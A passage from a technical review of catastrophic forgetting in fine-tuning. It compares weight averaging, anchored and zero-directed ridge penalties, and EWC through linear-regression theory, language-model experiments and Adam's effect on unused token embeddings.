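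The claim about forgetting is about the sum of upstream error and error on the new task. Any averaging reduces upstream error, as in the one-weight model, so no theorem is needed to show that alone. The sum can also fall while error on the new task rises, as it did in the one-weight table when the step shrank from 2/3 to 1/3.

The sum also turns out to be a measure by which fine-tuning does badly. Adding the lemma's two formulas for a ridge model gives

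sum for θ(λ) = sum for θ₀ + 2(σ² − nλζ)V

For any λ below λ′, the extra term is positive, so the fine-tuned model has a larger total error than the pre-trained model. At λ′ the two errors are equal. The theorem's second part compares averages with ridge models but not with the pre-trained model, which would also have outperformed the ridge models for λ below λ′.

Averaging has an advantage over stronger penalties on the sum, and its size depends on how unequal the directions are. The table shows a case similar to the one the theorem assumes, with 200 examples, noise variance 1 and ζ = 1. One strong input has mean square 1, and a hundred weak inputs each have mean square 0.01. These mean squares are the same on both tasks, and the inputs are uncorrelated in the fine-tuning data. With these values, nλ′ = 1.

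| Model | Upstream error | Downstream error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 2.505 | 0.505 | 3.010 |
| Ridge, λ = λ′ | 1.662 | 0.338 | 2.000 |
| Ridge, λ = 2λ′ | 1.360 | 0.380 | 1.740 |
| Ridge, λ best for the sum (186λ′) | 0.270 | 1.212 | 1.482 |
| Halfway between pre-trained and ridge at λ′ | 0.415 | 0.754 | 1.169 |

The sum is lowest when the weights move about half of the way along the strong direction and a third of the way along the weak ones. A single penalty cannot do both, because the strong direction has so much data that only an enormous λ limits it to half a step, and that λ freezes the weak directions almost completely. Averaging shortens every step by the same factor after the ridge penalty has set their relative lengths. The advantage of averaging is not always this large. With the one strong and one weak direction of the earlier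 comparison, and equal covariances on the two tasks, the best single penalty comes within half a percent of the best average.

### The simulations

Hao and colleagues also checked the theorem on artificial data with 10,000 weights and 40 or 60 examples per task. They set both the noise variance and ζ to 0.01, added one strong direction shared by the tasks, and plotted upstream against downstream error for averages with τ from 0 to 1. The averages gave a better trade-off than ridge models with various values of λ. In a second set of plots, which showed only downstream error, the best average had the lowest error, followed by ridge regression, unpenalised fine-tuning and the pre-trained model.

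The ranking agrees with the theorem, but the settings favour averaging. For the downstream comparison, Hao and colleagues fixed λ at 0.0000001 to imitate the difficulty of finding a good penalty. With their noise and task difference, λ′ is 1/n, or 0.025 for 40 examples. The ridge model therefore had almost no penalty, and the result does not show how averaging compares with a tuned ridge model.

For the trade-off plots they did tune λ, and report that 0.0001 gave the best error. This is 250 times smaller than λ′ for 40 examples and about 170 times smaller for 60. The paper does not comment on the gap or give the range of the search. The misplaced 1/n in the printed objective cannot explain the gap, because without the factor n the predicted value would be 1, which is even further away.

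The description also sets the number of active directions in the downstream task, q, equal to n, although the theorem requires q > n. The unpenalised fit is most unstable at q = n, where the variance term averaged over random datasets is infinite for Gaussian inputs, so almost any constraint on the fit improves it. The written description may not match what Hao and colleagues ran, because it lists 40 examples for a case whose plot is labelled n = 60, and it gives a single formula for the small upstream eigenvalues while also varying them between cases.

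### Three language models tuned on Dolly

The language-model experiments used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three openly available base models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned them on Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions and answers that covers creative writing, question answering, summarising, classification, brainstorming and information extraction. The downstream test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores each reply to 80 open-ended questions and their follow-ups from 1 to 10.

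They compared plain fine-tuning with fine-tuning under each of two penalties, one on the squared distance from the pre-trained weights and one on the squared size of the weights, which pulls them toward zero. They then averaged each penalised model with its base model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Anchored penalty | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
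| Penalty toward zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Anchored penalty, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |
| Penalty toward zero, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |

Both penalties improved on plain fine-tuning for every model, and averaging improved on both penalties by 0.07 to 0.29 points. The averaged model could have come out worse than the model it started from, because the search for τ covered 0.1 to 0.9 and did not include 1.

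These runs lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data. In a separate run on Llama without early stopping, MT-Bench scores fell quickly over further epochs, as expected if the model was fitting noise.

The table has no row for plain fine-tuning followed by averaging, the simplest case in the theory and the one where averaging should help most. It also has no scores for the base models, so readers cannot tell how much of the instruction-following ability came from fine-tuning, or how far each average had moved back toward a poor starting point.

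To measure forgetting, Hao and colleagues plotted Llama's MT-Bench scores against its accuracy on two upstream tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and Commonsense-QA. Among the individually fine-tuned models, those with high MT-Bench scores tended to have lost more upstream accuracy. The averaged models kept more of it at a similar MT-Bench score, especially with τ above 0.5. The two parabolas of the one-weight model predict this pattern, because near the downstream optimum a small step back toward the pre-trained weight barely hurts performance on the new task but immediately reduces forgetting.

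### Why the penalty toward zero did better

In the linear theory, the anchored penalty should do better than the penalty toward zero because it pulls the weights toward values that are already nearly right. But the penalty toward zero scored higher on Llama and Qwen, both before and after averaging, and the anchored penalty scored higher only on Gemma. Hao and colleagues write that the penalty toward zero won in "almost all settings", although it won in four of six, and they leave the reason open.

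Chance may account for some of the differences, which before averaging are 0.06 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. The difference of 0.26 on Qwen after averaging is harder to attribute to chance.

The search for λ is a likelier cause. Hao and colleagues tried four values between 0.001 and 0.01. The penalty toward zero pulls on each weight in proportion to its full size from the first step. The anchored penalty pulls in proportion to how far the weight has moved, which is zero at first and stays small during gentle fine-tuning. The same λ therefore pulls weights far more strongly toward zero than toward their pre-trained values, so a range that suits the penalty toward zero can be too weak for the anchored penalty.

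The table gives some evidence that the anchored penalty was too weak. Averaging improved the anchored model for all three language models, and in the linear theory this happens only when λ is below λ′. If the theory applies to these models, a stronger anchored penalty would have closed part of the gap, and if it doesn't, the experiment can't confirm the theorem.

Hao and colleagues trained with Adam, so neither penalty is quite the one that the theorem analyses. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight, including the penalty's contribution, by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. The penalty's pull is therefore not proportional to λ, whereas in ridge regression it is.

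It is also unclear how much the penalty toward zero harms upstream performance. The trade-off plots only include averages that start from anchored models, so they do not show how much the best-scoring averages for Llama and Qwen had forgotten. In linear regression, given enough training, a penalty toward zero would shrink to zero every weight that the fine-tuning data do not support.

### What eighty questions can show

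To measure the effect of chance, Hao and colleagues trained Llama with the penalty toward zero and an average at τ = 0.8 five times, using different random seeds. The scores ranged from 5.84 to 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06, which they consider small compared with the gaps in the table.

The largest gaps do exceed the variation between runs. If two independent runs each have a standard deviation of 0.06, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.085. The gap of 0.28 on Llama between plain fine-tuning and the best average is more than three times that, but the gap of 0.10 between plain fine-tuning and the anchored penalty is barely more than one standard deviation. The lowest of the five averaged runs scored 5.84, the same as the table's score for the same penalty without averaging.

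Repeating the training does not show how much the scores depend on the choice of questions, because all five runs answered the same 80. If marks on individual questions have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is only a guess, the mean of 80 marks has a standard error of 0.22, larger than most of the gaps in the table. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels part of this error, but the paper does not give the marks for each question, which are needed to calculate how much.

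Averaging helped in all six comparisons, which is better evidence than the gap in any one of them. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, this would happen by chance once in 64 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons share their questions, their judge and, in pairs, their base models.

GPT-4, the judge, also wrote 600 validation samples in the style of MT-Bench, and Hao and colleagues chose the learning rate, λ and τ by the loss on these samples. A model has a low loss on them when it predicts GPT-4's wording well, so the procedure favoured models that write like GPT-4. The score therefore measures style as well as ability, though this does not bias the comparison toward averaging in any obvious way.

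### Noise, or skills that the test needs

If averaging does raise MT-Bench scores, the reason may differ from the one in the theorem. In the theorem, the model trains and tests on the same task, and full fine-tuning falls short of the best step because of label noise. In the experiment, the model trains on Dolly but is tested on MT-Bench, which includes mathematics, coding and reasoning, none of which are among Dolly's categories. A model that forgets some mathematics while training on Dolly will score lower on MT-Bench, and averaging can restore the lost marks. The gain would then come from reversing ordinary forgetting, since MT-Bench is partly a test of upstream abilities.

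*Learning from the Undesirable* (2025) fine-tuned several models on a filtered set of 3,000 Dolly examples and found such losses on some of its eleven benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 44.0 to 50.6 on a pair of tests for toxicity and truthfulness, but fell from 37.9 to 37.0 on mathematics and from 66.1 to 64.8 on reasoning. The chat version of the same model fell from 60.5 to 56.6 on mathematics. Two weaker models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, improved at mathematics, so the effect depends on what the model could do before fine-tuning.

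*Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a result from averaging a reasoning model with a version of it fine-tuned on medical questions. The averaged model's accuracy on the medical test did not follow a straight line between the accuracies of the two models. According to the paper, this is because some of the original model's abilities, such as checking and correcting its own reasoning, also help with medical questions.

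One of Hao and colleagues' own results suggests otherwise. When they fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, averaging raised its score from 5.83 to 5.99 on MT-Bench, but only from 73.71 to 73.87 on Commonsense-QA and from 65.29 to 65.31 on MMLU. If averaging had worked by restoring lost skills, one might expect larger gains on the last two tests. However, neither covers coding or open-ended writing, and the LoRA model may have lost little.

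A test closer to the theorem's assumptions comes from image recognition. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a model that matches images with text on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. On this target dataset, the halfway average scored 91.5 on one measure, against 91.1 for the fine-tuned model, and 36.0 against 31.1 on another. On a separate set of birds that the fine-tuning had not covered, the first measure rose from 71.6 to 82.3. A second way of training gave similar results, but all the evidence comes from one model and one seed.

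Averaging does not always help the target task. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* also fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on mathematical problems and then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the base weights.

| Share of base weights | Average on general benchmarks | Accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.54 | 28.73 |
| 20% | 25.22 | 28.58 |
| 30% | 25.73 | 25.70 |
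| 40% | 26.43 | 20.39 |

General ability recovered slowly, while accuracy on mathematics fell slightly at first and then steeply. In the linear model, this corresponds to a large task difference and little noise, where the best τ is close to 1 and a halfway average loses much of what the model has learned. The decline fits a parabola near its top, but accuracy is not squared error, and the four points would also fit other curves.

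Separating noise from lost skills would require several fine-tuning runs on non-overlapping samples of the same data. Averaging those models with one another, without the base model, would reduce the variance but not the bias. If this produced most of the gain that Hao and colleagues obtained by averaging with the base model, noise would be the likely cause. Their five repeated runs cannot test this because they used different random seeds but the same Dolly examples.

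## When both tasks have the same right answer: forgetting as amplified noise

Fine-tuning can damage a model even when the old and new tasks have the same correct weights. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, studied this case using two linear regressions that share one correct weight vector, w\*. The task difference ζ is zero, so in their main theorem all the expected forgetting comes from noise in the labels. The tasks differ only in their inputs, which determine how much each direction in weight space matters to each task. Hao and colleagues instead assumed that the tasks have different correct weights, but that each direction in which the weights move matters equally to both tasks.

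### Splitting the excess risk

Each task has n examples with label noise of variance σ². Pre-training is an ordinary least-squares fit to the upstream data, which gives θ₀. Fine-tuning is again anchored ridge regression, with λ as the penalty per example.

Li and colleagues judge the result by its excess risk, which is the sum of the upstream and downstream errors minus the lowest sum that any weights could reach. Because w\* is best for both tasks, this splits exactly:

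excess risk = forgetting + intransigence

Forgetting has its usual meaning. Intransigence here is the downstream error above its minimum, plus the amount by which the upstream error already exceeded its minimum before fine-tuning. The second part is error left over from pre-training. It is unrelated to learning the new task, but the two sides would not balance without it. It averages σ²/n for each direction that the upstream data cover, whatever λ is, so it does not affect comparisons between penalties.

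### Where the noise does damage

Suppose the same axes make the inputs uncorrelated on both tasks. Along one such axis, H₁ and H₂ are the mean squares of the upstream and downstream inputs. The squared upstream inputs sum to nH₁, so the pre-trained weight has variance σ²/(nH₁). Multiplying by H₁, the importance of this direction upstream, gives an upstream error of σ²/n.

Fine-tuning without a penalty discards this estimate and fits a new one to the downstream data, with variance σ²/(nH₂). The upstream error becomes (σ²/n) × H₁/H₂. Subtracting the earlier error and adding up the directions gives

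expected forgetting = (σ²/n) × (tr[H₁H₂⁻¹] − rank[H₁H₂])

The rank counts the directions that both datasets cover. The inverse leaves out directions that the downstream data do not cover at all, because the weights do not move in those directions.

The harm comes from directions that the downstream data barely cover. A few weak inputs are enough to make least squares replace the old weight, but far too few to estimate the new one accurately. As in the earlier example with a strong and a weak direction, the error has little effect on the downstream task but a large effect on the upstream task if that task relies on the weight.

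The order of the tasks therefore matters. If the downstream data cover every shared direction better than the upstream data did, H₁/H₂ is below 1 in all of them and forgetting is negative. Training on narrow data after broad data is the harmful order, and language models are usually trained this way.

### One direction with ten thousand examples

Suppose n = 10,000, H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 1/n. The squared downstream inputs add up to 1, so the ten thousand fine-tuning examples contain only as much information about this weight as a single measurement at x = 1. Pre-training provided the equivalent of ten thousand such measurements. Unpenalised fine-tuning discards that information and estimates the weight from the fine-tuning data alone, so forgetting is (σ²/10,000) × (10,000 − 1), or 0.9999σ².

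With a penalty, the weight moves only a fraction H₂/(H₂ + λ) of the way to its new estimate, and the theorem gives

expected forgetting = (σ²/n) × (H₁ − H₂ − 2λ)H₂/(H₂ + λ)²

| λ | Fraction of the full step | Forgetting, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.2499 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.0082 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000096 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | −0.00000001 |

A penalty of 0.01 reduces forgetting to about a ten-thousandth of the noise variance. It also reduces the downstream error in this direction from 0.0001σ² to about 0.00000002σ², because the pre-trained weight was a far better estimate for both tasks.

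Forgetting turns negative once 2λ exceeds H₁ − H₂, which in this example happens when λ passes a value just under 0.5. As in the one-weight model with an imperfect starting point, a mixture of the old and new estimates can be more accurate than either. The best mixture has λ = H₁ and weights each estimate in proportion to the data behind it, as a single regression on both datasets would. In this example the gain is negligible, since one measurement adds little to ten thousand. If the two covariances are equal, the best mixture halves the pre-trained model's upstream error.

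The same reasoning suggests that a model that has already learned from many tasks needs a stronger penalty, because its weights were fitted to more data. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) proves that the best penalty strength grows nearly linearly with the number of tasks.

In Li and colleagues' formulas, the upstream and downstream errors along a single direction that pre-training covered are both multiples of the variance of the same weight. As the penalty λ increases, both errors fall until λ reaches H₁ and then both rise, so there is no trade-off between them along that direction. Li and colleagues describe a stronger penalty as reducing forgetting but "unavoidably" increasing intransigence. That trade-off arises when directions need different penalties, or when the downstream task needs a direction that pre-training never covered.

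### When a single penalty is enough

The paper's Example 2, with noise variance 1, includes such an uncovered direction. Along the first direction, H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 1/n, as above, so unpenalised fine-tuning forgets catastrophically. Along the second, which is the uncovered one, H₁ = 0 and H₂ = n^(−2/3). The right weight there is 1, but pre-training left it at zero because the upstream data contained nothing about it. A few other directions have H₁ = H₂ = 1 and cause no difficulty.

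A strong penalty protects the first weight but hinders learning the second. Li and colleagues choose λ = n^(−2/3) and show that both forgetting and intransigence then shrink at least as fast as n^(−2/3). The table gives the calculations for the first two directions when n = 10,000.

| Model | Forgetting | Downstream error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0 | 0.00215 | 0.00215 |
| No penalty | 0.99990 | 0.00020 | 1.00010 |
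| λ = n^(−2/3) = 0.00215 | 0.00196 | 0.00056 | 0.00252 |
| λ = 0.0055, the best for the sum | 0.00032 | 0.00112 | 0.00144 |

The penalty prevents catastrophic forgetting, but the example is weak evidence that it allows useful learning. The second direction matters so little downstream that ignoring it adds only n^(−2/3) to the error. The pre-trained model therefore achieves the same rate without any fine-tuning, and at n = 10,000 its error is lower than that of the model fine-tuned with the paper's choice of λ. With a better-tuned λ, fine-tuning reduces the pre-trained model's error by about a third.

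### When no single penalty works

In Example 3, the downstream data cover two directions equally weakly, with H₂ = 1/n for both. Upstream, the first direction has H₁ = 1 and the second has H₁ = 1/n². The pre-trained model estimates the first weight accurately, so fine-tuning should keep it. Its estimate of the second weight is almost pure noise, with variance nσ², so fine-tuning should replace it.

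A single λ cannot do both, because it moves both weights by the same fraction p. A share p of the new noise remains in the first direction, which adds about p²σ² to the upstream excess risk, and a share 1 − p of the old noise remains in the second, which adds about (1 − p)²σ² downstream. The sum is at least σ²/2 for every λ, however large n is, whereas joint training on both datasets reduces the excess risk to 2σ²/n. Setting the penalties in the two directions to the values of H₁, 1 and 1/n², would match joint training exactly, which is the argument for weighting penalties by direction.

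This failure also depends on how the model was pre-trained. Without a penalty, least squares gets the second weight badly wrong because it fits a direction with almost no data. Li and colleagues assume that the true weights have length at most 1, so a light ridge penalty during pre-training would have left that weight near zero and added only about 1/n to the downstream error. Fine-tuning would then not have been needed to repair it.

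Their simulations cover a range of mismatches between the two tasks in 200 dimensions. The upstream eigenvalues (the values of H₁ along its axes) are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. In the problem Q(k, l), the downstream task has the same eigenvalues, but with the order of the first k reversed and, separately, the order of the next l. The most important upstream direction is the fifth most important downstream in Q(5,0), and the fifteenth in Q(15,0), where its downstream eigenvalue is 1/16,384. Q(15,15) also reverses the next fifteen eigenvalues, which are much smaller.

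| Problem | Unpenalised forgetting from the formula, n = 2,000 | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Q(5,0) | 0.008σ² | All methods improve with n at about the same rate as joint training |
| Q(15,0) | 10.9σ² | Unpenalised fine-tuning falls far behind; a tuned penalty keeps pace |
| Q(15,15) | 21.8σ² | Both fall far behind joint training |

Unpenalised forgetting differs by only a factor of two between the last two problems, so its size does not determine whether a penalty can prevent it. In Q(15,0), a λ well above 1/16,384 protects the first direction, and one well below 1 still lets the model correct its noisiest pre-trained weights. In Q(15,15), some noisy weights have downstream eigenvalues as small as 1/32,768, so correcting them requires a λ too weak to protect the first direction, which is the same conflict as in Example 3.

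### Dropping the assumptions

A shared optimum is plausible when fine-tuning adds examples of a task that the model already performs, such as translation in a new subject area. It is less plausible when the aim is to change the model's behaviour. An appendix by Li and colleagues drops this assumption, which adds the upstream bias of the one-weight model to the forgetting, multiplied along each axis by H₁. More data reduce only the noise, so with fixed covariances noise dominates when data are scarce and the task difference dominates when they are plentiful. (The appendix still equates forgetting plus intransigence with the excess risk. With different optima this is no longer exact, because no weights reach both minima at once.)

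Forgetting can occur even without noise if we drop the assumption that both covariances have the same axes, or "commute". Suppose that the right weights for both tasks are (0, 1) and that every upstream input is (1, 0). Pre-training from zero gives (0, 0), which predicts every upstream label correctly. Every downstream input is (1, 1), with the label 1. Fine-tuning moves the weights to the nearest point that fits this data, (½, ½), which changes the upstream prediction from 0 to ½. The downstream data fix only the sum of the two weights, so fine-tuning divides the correction equally between them, although only the second weight was wrong.

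*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) is about this noise-free kind of forgetting and the task orders under which it eventually disappears. For random orders, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) gives an upper bound on average forgetting that is proportional to 1/k after k tasks. This is reassuring for a model repeatedly trained on the same kinds of task, but we can infer little from it about a single round of fine-tuning.

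The main theorem also treats the inputs as fixed and measures error on the same inputs used for training. In a follow-up, *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, Li, Wu and Braverman kept the shared optimum but drew the inputs at random. They again found that unpenalised training forgets catastrophically when the covariances differ, so the effect does not depend on reusing the training inputs.

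The effect depends on how training proceeds. In *Understanding Forgetting in Continual Learning with Linear Regression*, Ding, Ji and colleagues (2024) analysed stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small samples of the data. They found that forgetting tends to increase when tasks with larger eigenvalues come later, whereas in the least-squares formula a larger H₂ reduces it. A likely reason is that least squares fits the new task fully along every direction in which its data vary, while a limited number of gradient steps moves the weights far only along directions with large eigenvalues.

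*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) derives a formula for the change in a network's old-task outputs, similar to the one for anchored ridge regression. The formula is exact if only a linear last layer trains, and in that case its predictions, made before training, matched the real changes almost perfectly. When all the weights train, the features that feed the last layer also change, and the formula is an approximation that holds near the starting weights.

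### Tokens that the new data never use

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting in the language models they studied to weights that the new data barely use. They examined the output embeddings, the rows of weights in the last layer that turn the model's internal state into a score for each token. They trained the models on 40 million tokens of Korean text without replay and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and computer code.

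To find where the damage occurred, they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. In five settings with models of up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31.3% to 51.0% and did not reduce learning of Korean. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network, between the embeddings and the last layer, reduced forgetting by only 0.4% to 12.3%.

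Han and colleagues trace the damage to a combination of the loss and the optimiser. At every position in the Korean text, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others, so the score of a token that never occurs only goes down. The gradients behind these decreases are tiny, but Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so the affected weights move almost as fast as those with large gradients.

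Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, normally 10⁻⁸, to this divisor. Increasing epsilon to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone makes steps tiny again when gradients are tiny. Han and colleagues tested this on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights.

| Model | Forgetting, standard epsilon | Forgetting, raised epsilon | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160M | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% |
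| Pythia, 410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia, 1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia, 12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

The headline range of 39.4% to 67.9% excludes the smallest model, which collapsed at the learning rate chosen by the study's usual rule, so its row comes from a lower rate. The range is based on two or three runs per model. With six runs, the average reduction for the 410-million-weight Pythia model fell to 32.7%, and the model learned 7% less Korean with the raised epsilon than with the standard one, though its results varied widely between runs. The other models in the range learned slightly better with the raised epsilon.

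As in the linear theory, the damage occurs where the old task depends on the weights but the new data provide little information about them. Korean text, for example, rarely contains the English tokens that are essential to the old task. The remedies are also similar, because both restrain a weight most when the new data provide the least information about it. An anchored penalty lets a weight move a fraction H₂/(H₂ + λ) of the way to the new task's optimum, and epsilon multiplies each step by g/(g + epsilon), where g is Adam's estimate of the gradient's size.

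However, the damage here is mainly upstream bias, whereas in the theory of Li and colleagues it is upstream variance. The push on unused tokens is nearly the same at every step. Among the weights with the smallest gradients, the net movement over 120 steps was 67% to 90% of the total distance travelled, compared with about 9% for a random walk. Another sample of Korean text would push the English tokens down again, so averaging models trained on fresh samples would leave most of this drift in place.

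Part of this bias comes from the optimiser and has no counterpart in a least-squares fit. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analysed a model that learns only how often each token occurs, trained with RMSProp, which rescales gradients essentially as Adam does but has no momentum. The model gives a token 77% of its true probability if the token appears at regular intervals as long as the optimiser's memory, and 22% if the intervals are five times as long. A smaller learning rate does not help, but plain stochastic gradient descent has no such bias. Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, had already identified the same rescaling as a cause of distorted embeddings.

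The drift is also partly useful, since a model writing Korean should give English tokens low scores. The rows of unused tokens moved largely in one shared direction. When Han and colleagues removed this shared movement after training, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting at best, and removing all of it made the models worse at Korean. The remaining movement of the same rows protected the old abilities, and removing it made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

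How much a model forgot also depended on the vocabulary of the new data. For the 410-million-weight Pythia model, tokens that were rare in the mathematics data made up 34% of the upstream test text, compared with 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting was 0.043 after training on mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. A higher learning rate roughly quadrupled the Korean figure, but a quarter of it would still be the largest of the three.

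The result was different when Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on familiar vocabulary, using Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers. Freezing the output embeddings removed at most 2.7% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% and 40% in the two models, but also reduced learning by 6% and 4%.

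## Penalties on distance from the pre-trained weights

A penalty of equal strength on every weight is a crude way to prevent forgetting, because the upstream task depends far more on some weights than on others. The table shows three penalties that developers add to the fine-tuning loss. In it, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ₀ᵢ is its pre-trained value.

| Penalty | Term added to the loss |
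|---|---|
| Weight decay | λ Σ θᵢ² |
| Anchored penalty (L2-SP) | λ Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² |

Hao and colleagues compared the anchored penalty with weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. The name L2-SP, in which SP stands for "starting point", comes from 2018 work on image networks by Li and colleagues. A new classification task usually needs a new last layer, which has no pre-trained values, so they pull that layer toward zero and all other weights toward their pre-trained values. EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies each weight's squared distance from its pre-trained value by Fᵢ, an estimate of how much the upstream task depends on weight i.

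Suppose a pre-trained weight is 10, the fine-tuning data alone would put it at 11, and the squared inputs for this weight sum to 4. With λ = 4, weight decay gives a weight of 5.5 and the anchored penalty gives 10.5. EWC gives 10.2 if Fᵢ is 4, and 10.8 if Fᵢ is 0.25.

### Deriving EWC from Bayes' rule

Let D₁ be the upstream data and D₂ the downstream data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the weights θ in light of both:

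p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) × p(θ | D₁)

The last factor is the upstream posterior, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is after pre-training. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of the fine-tuning loss and −log p(θ | D₁). Minimising this sum would be equivalent to training on both datasets, but computing the second term exactly requires all the upstream data.

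The Laplace approximation replaces the upstream posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. If pre-training has reached the peak, θ₀, the slope there is zero, and a second-order Taylor expansion gives

−log p(θ | D₁) ≈ constant + ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ₀)

The matrix Λ is the curvature at the peak. When the number of upstream examples, n₁, is large, Λ is close to n₁F, where F is the Fisher information matrix. To estimate F, one takes an upstream input, draws a label from the model's own predictions and computes the gradient g of that label's log-probability. The average of ggᵀ over many inputs and labels is the estimate of F. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries of F and replaces the factor n₁/2 with an adjustable λ.

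For linear regression the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, so the expansion loses nothing. F is then H₁/σ², and fine-tuning with the full matrix minimises

‖X₂θ − y₂‖² + n₁(θ − θ₀)ᵀ H₁ (θ − θ₀)

This has the same solution as a single regression on both datasets. In a neural network, the approximation holds only near θ₀. The derivation also assumes that one set of weights produced both datasets, so the task difference ζ is zero.

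### What the diagonal leaves out

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider et al., 2025) points out that a diagonal approximation discards all information about how weights interact, both within a layer and across layers. Suppose a model has two weights and every upstream input is (1, 1), so that upstream predictions depend only on the sum of the weights. Raising both weights by 1 changes each prediction by 2, a squared error of 4. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. H₁ has a 1 in all four entries, and the full matrix correctly penalises these two changes by 4 and 0, whereas the diagonal penalises both by 2.

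Now suppose fine-tuning consists of a single example with input (1, 0), and fitting it requires the first weight to rise by 1. With a weak full-matrix penalty, the second weight falls by 1, which keeps the upstream predictions the same. With a weak diagonal penalty, the second weight does not move, and every upstream prediction changes by 1. The two diagonal entries are equal here, so EWC does no better than the plain anchored penalty.

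### A full matrix and its cost

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, prove that a full-matrix penalty eliminates forgetting in realisable linear regression, where there is no noise and some set of weights fits both tasks exactly. The proof is short. Fine-tuning minimises

‖X₂θ − y₂‖² + λ‖X₁(θ − θ₀)‖²

The second term, the penalty with matrix X₁ᵀX₁, equals the sum of the squared changes in the model's predictions on the upstream inputs. Both terms are zero at the weights that fit both tasks. So for every λ above zero, any minimiser must make both terms zero, which leaves the upstream predictions unchanged. According to Evron and colleagues, this guarantee extends to deep linear networks and to non-linear networks that behave almost linearly near their starting weights.

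The guarantee fails for classification, where a range of outputs is correct rather than a single value. For instance, a classifier that predicts the sign of a weighted sum might have two upstream examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1. Pre-training with a weak penalty gives weights proportional to (1, 1), which fit both examples equally well. The Fisher matrix is therefore a multiple of the identity, and EWC reduces to the plain anchored penalty, as in Evron and colleagues' counterexample. The downstream task has one example, (½, −1), also labelled +1. When the penalty is very weak, fine-tuning moves the weights to the nearest point at which this example scores at least 1, which is (1.6, −0.2). The second upstream example then has a negative score and the wrong label, although the weights (4, 1) would have classified all three examples correctly.

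The full matrix also needs a lot of memory, because it has d² entries for d weights. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of the entries need to be stored, but at two bytes each they would still take 9 million terabytes for a model with 3 billion weights. Even for a LoRA update with 9 million trainable weights, they would take 81 terabytes. The diagonal needs only one extra number per weight.

If there are fewer upstream examples than weights, the penalty can be computed from the upstream inputs themselves, which take less memory to store than the matrix. The follow-up by Li, Wu and Braverman on random inputs covers intermediate options, where the penalty uses a limited number of stored vectors. Storing more vectors takes more memory but lowers the excess risk.

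### Which directions need a strong penalty

In the one-weight model with an imperfect starting point, the best penalty for the downstream task was σ²/(ζ + s), where s is the mean squared error left over from pre-training. Along an axis i that n₁ upstream examples cover with importance H₁ᵢ, s is σ²/(n₁H₁ᵢ) if the noise is the same on both tasks, which gives

best penalty along axis i = σ² / (ζ + σ²/(n₁H₁ᵢ))

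The table shows its values for σ² = 1 and a million upstream examples.

| Upstream importance H₁ᵢ | Best penalty, ζ = 0 | Best penalty, ζ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |

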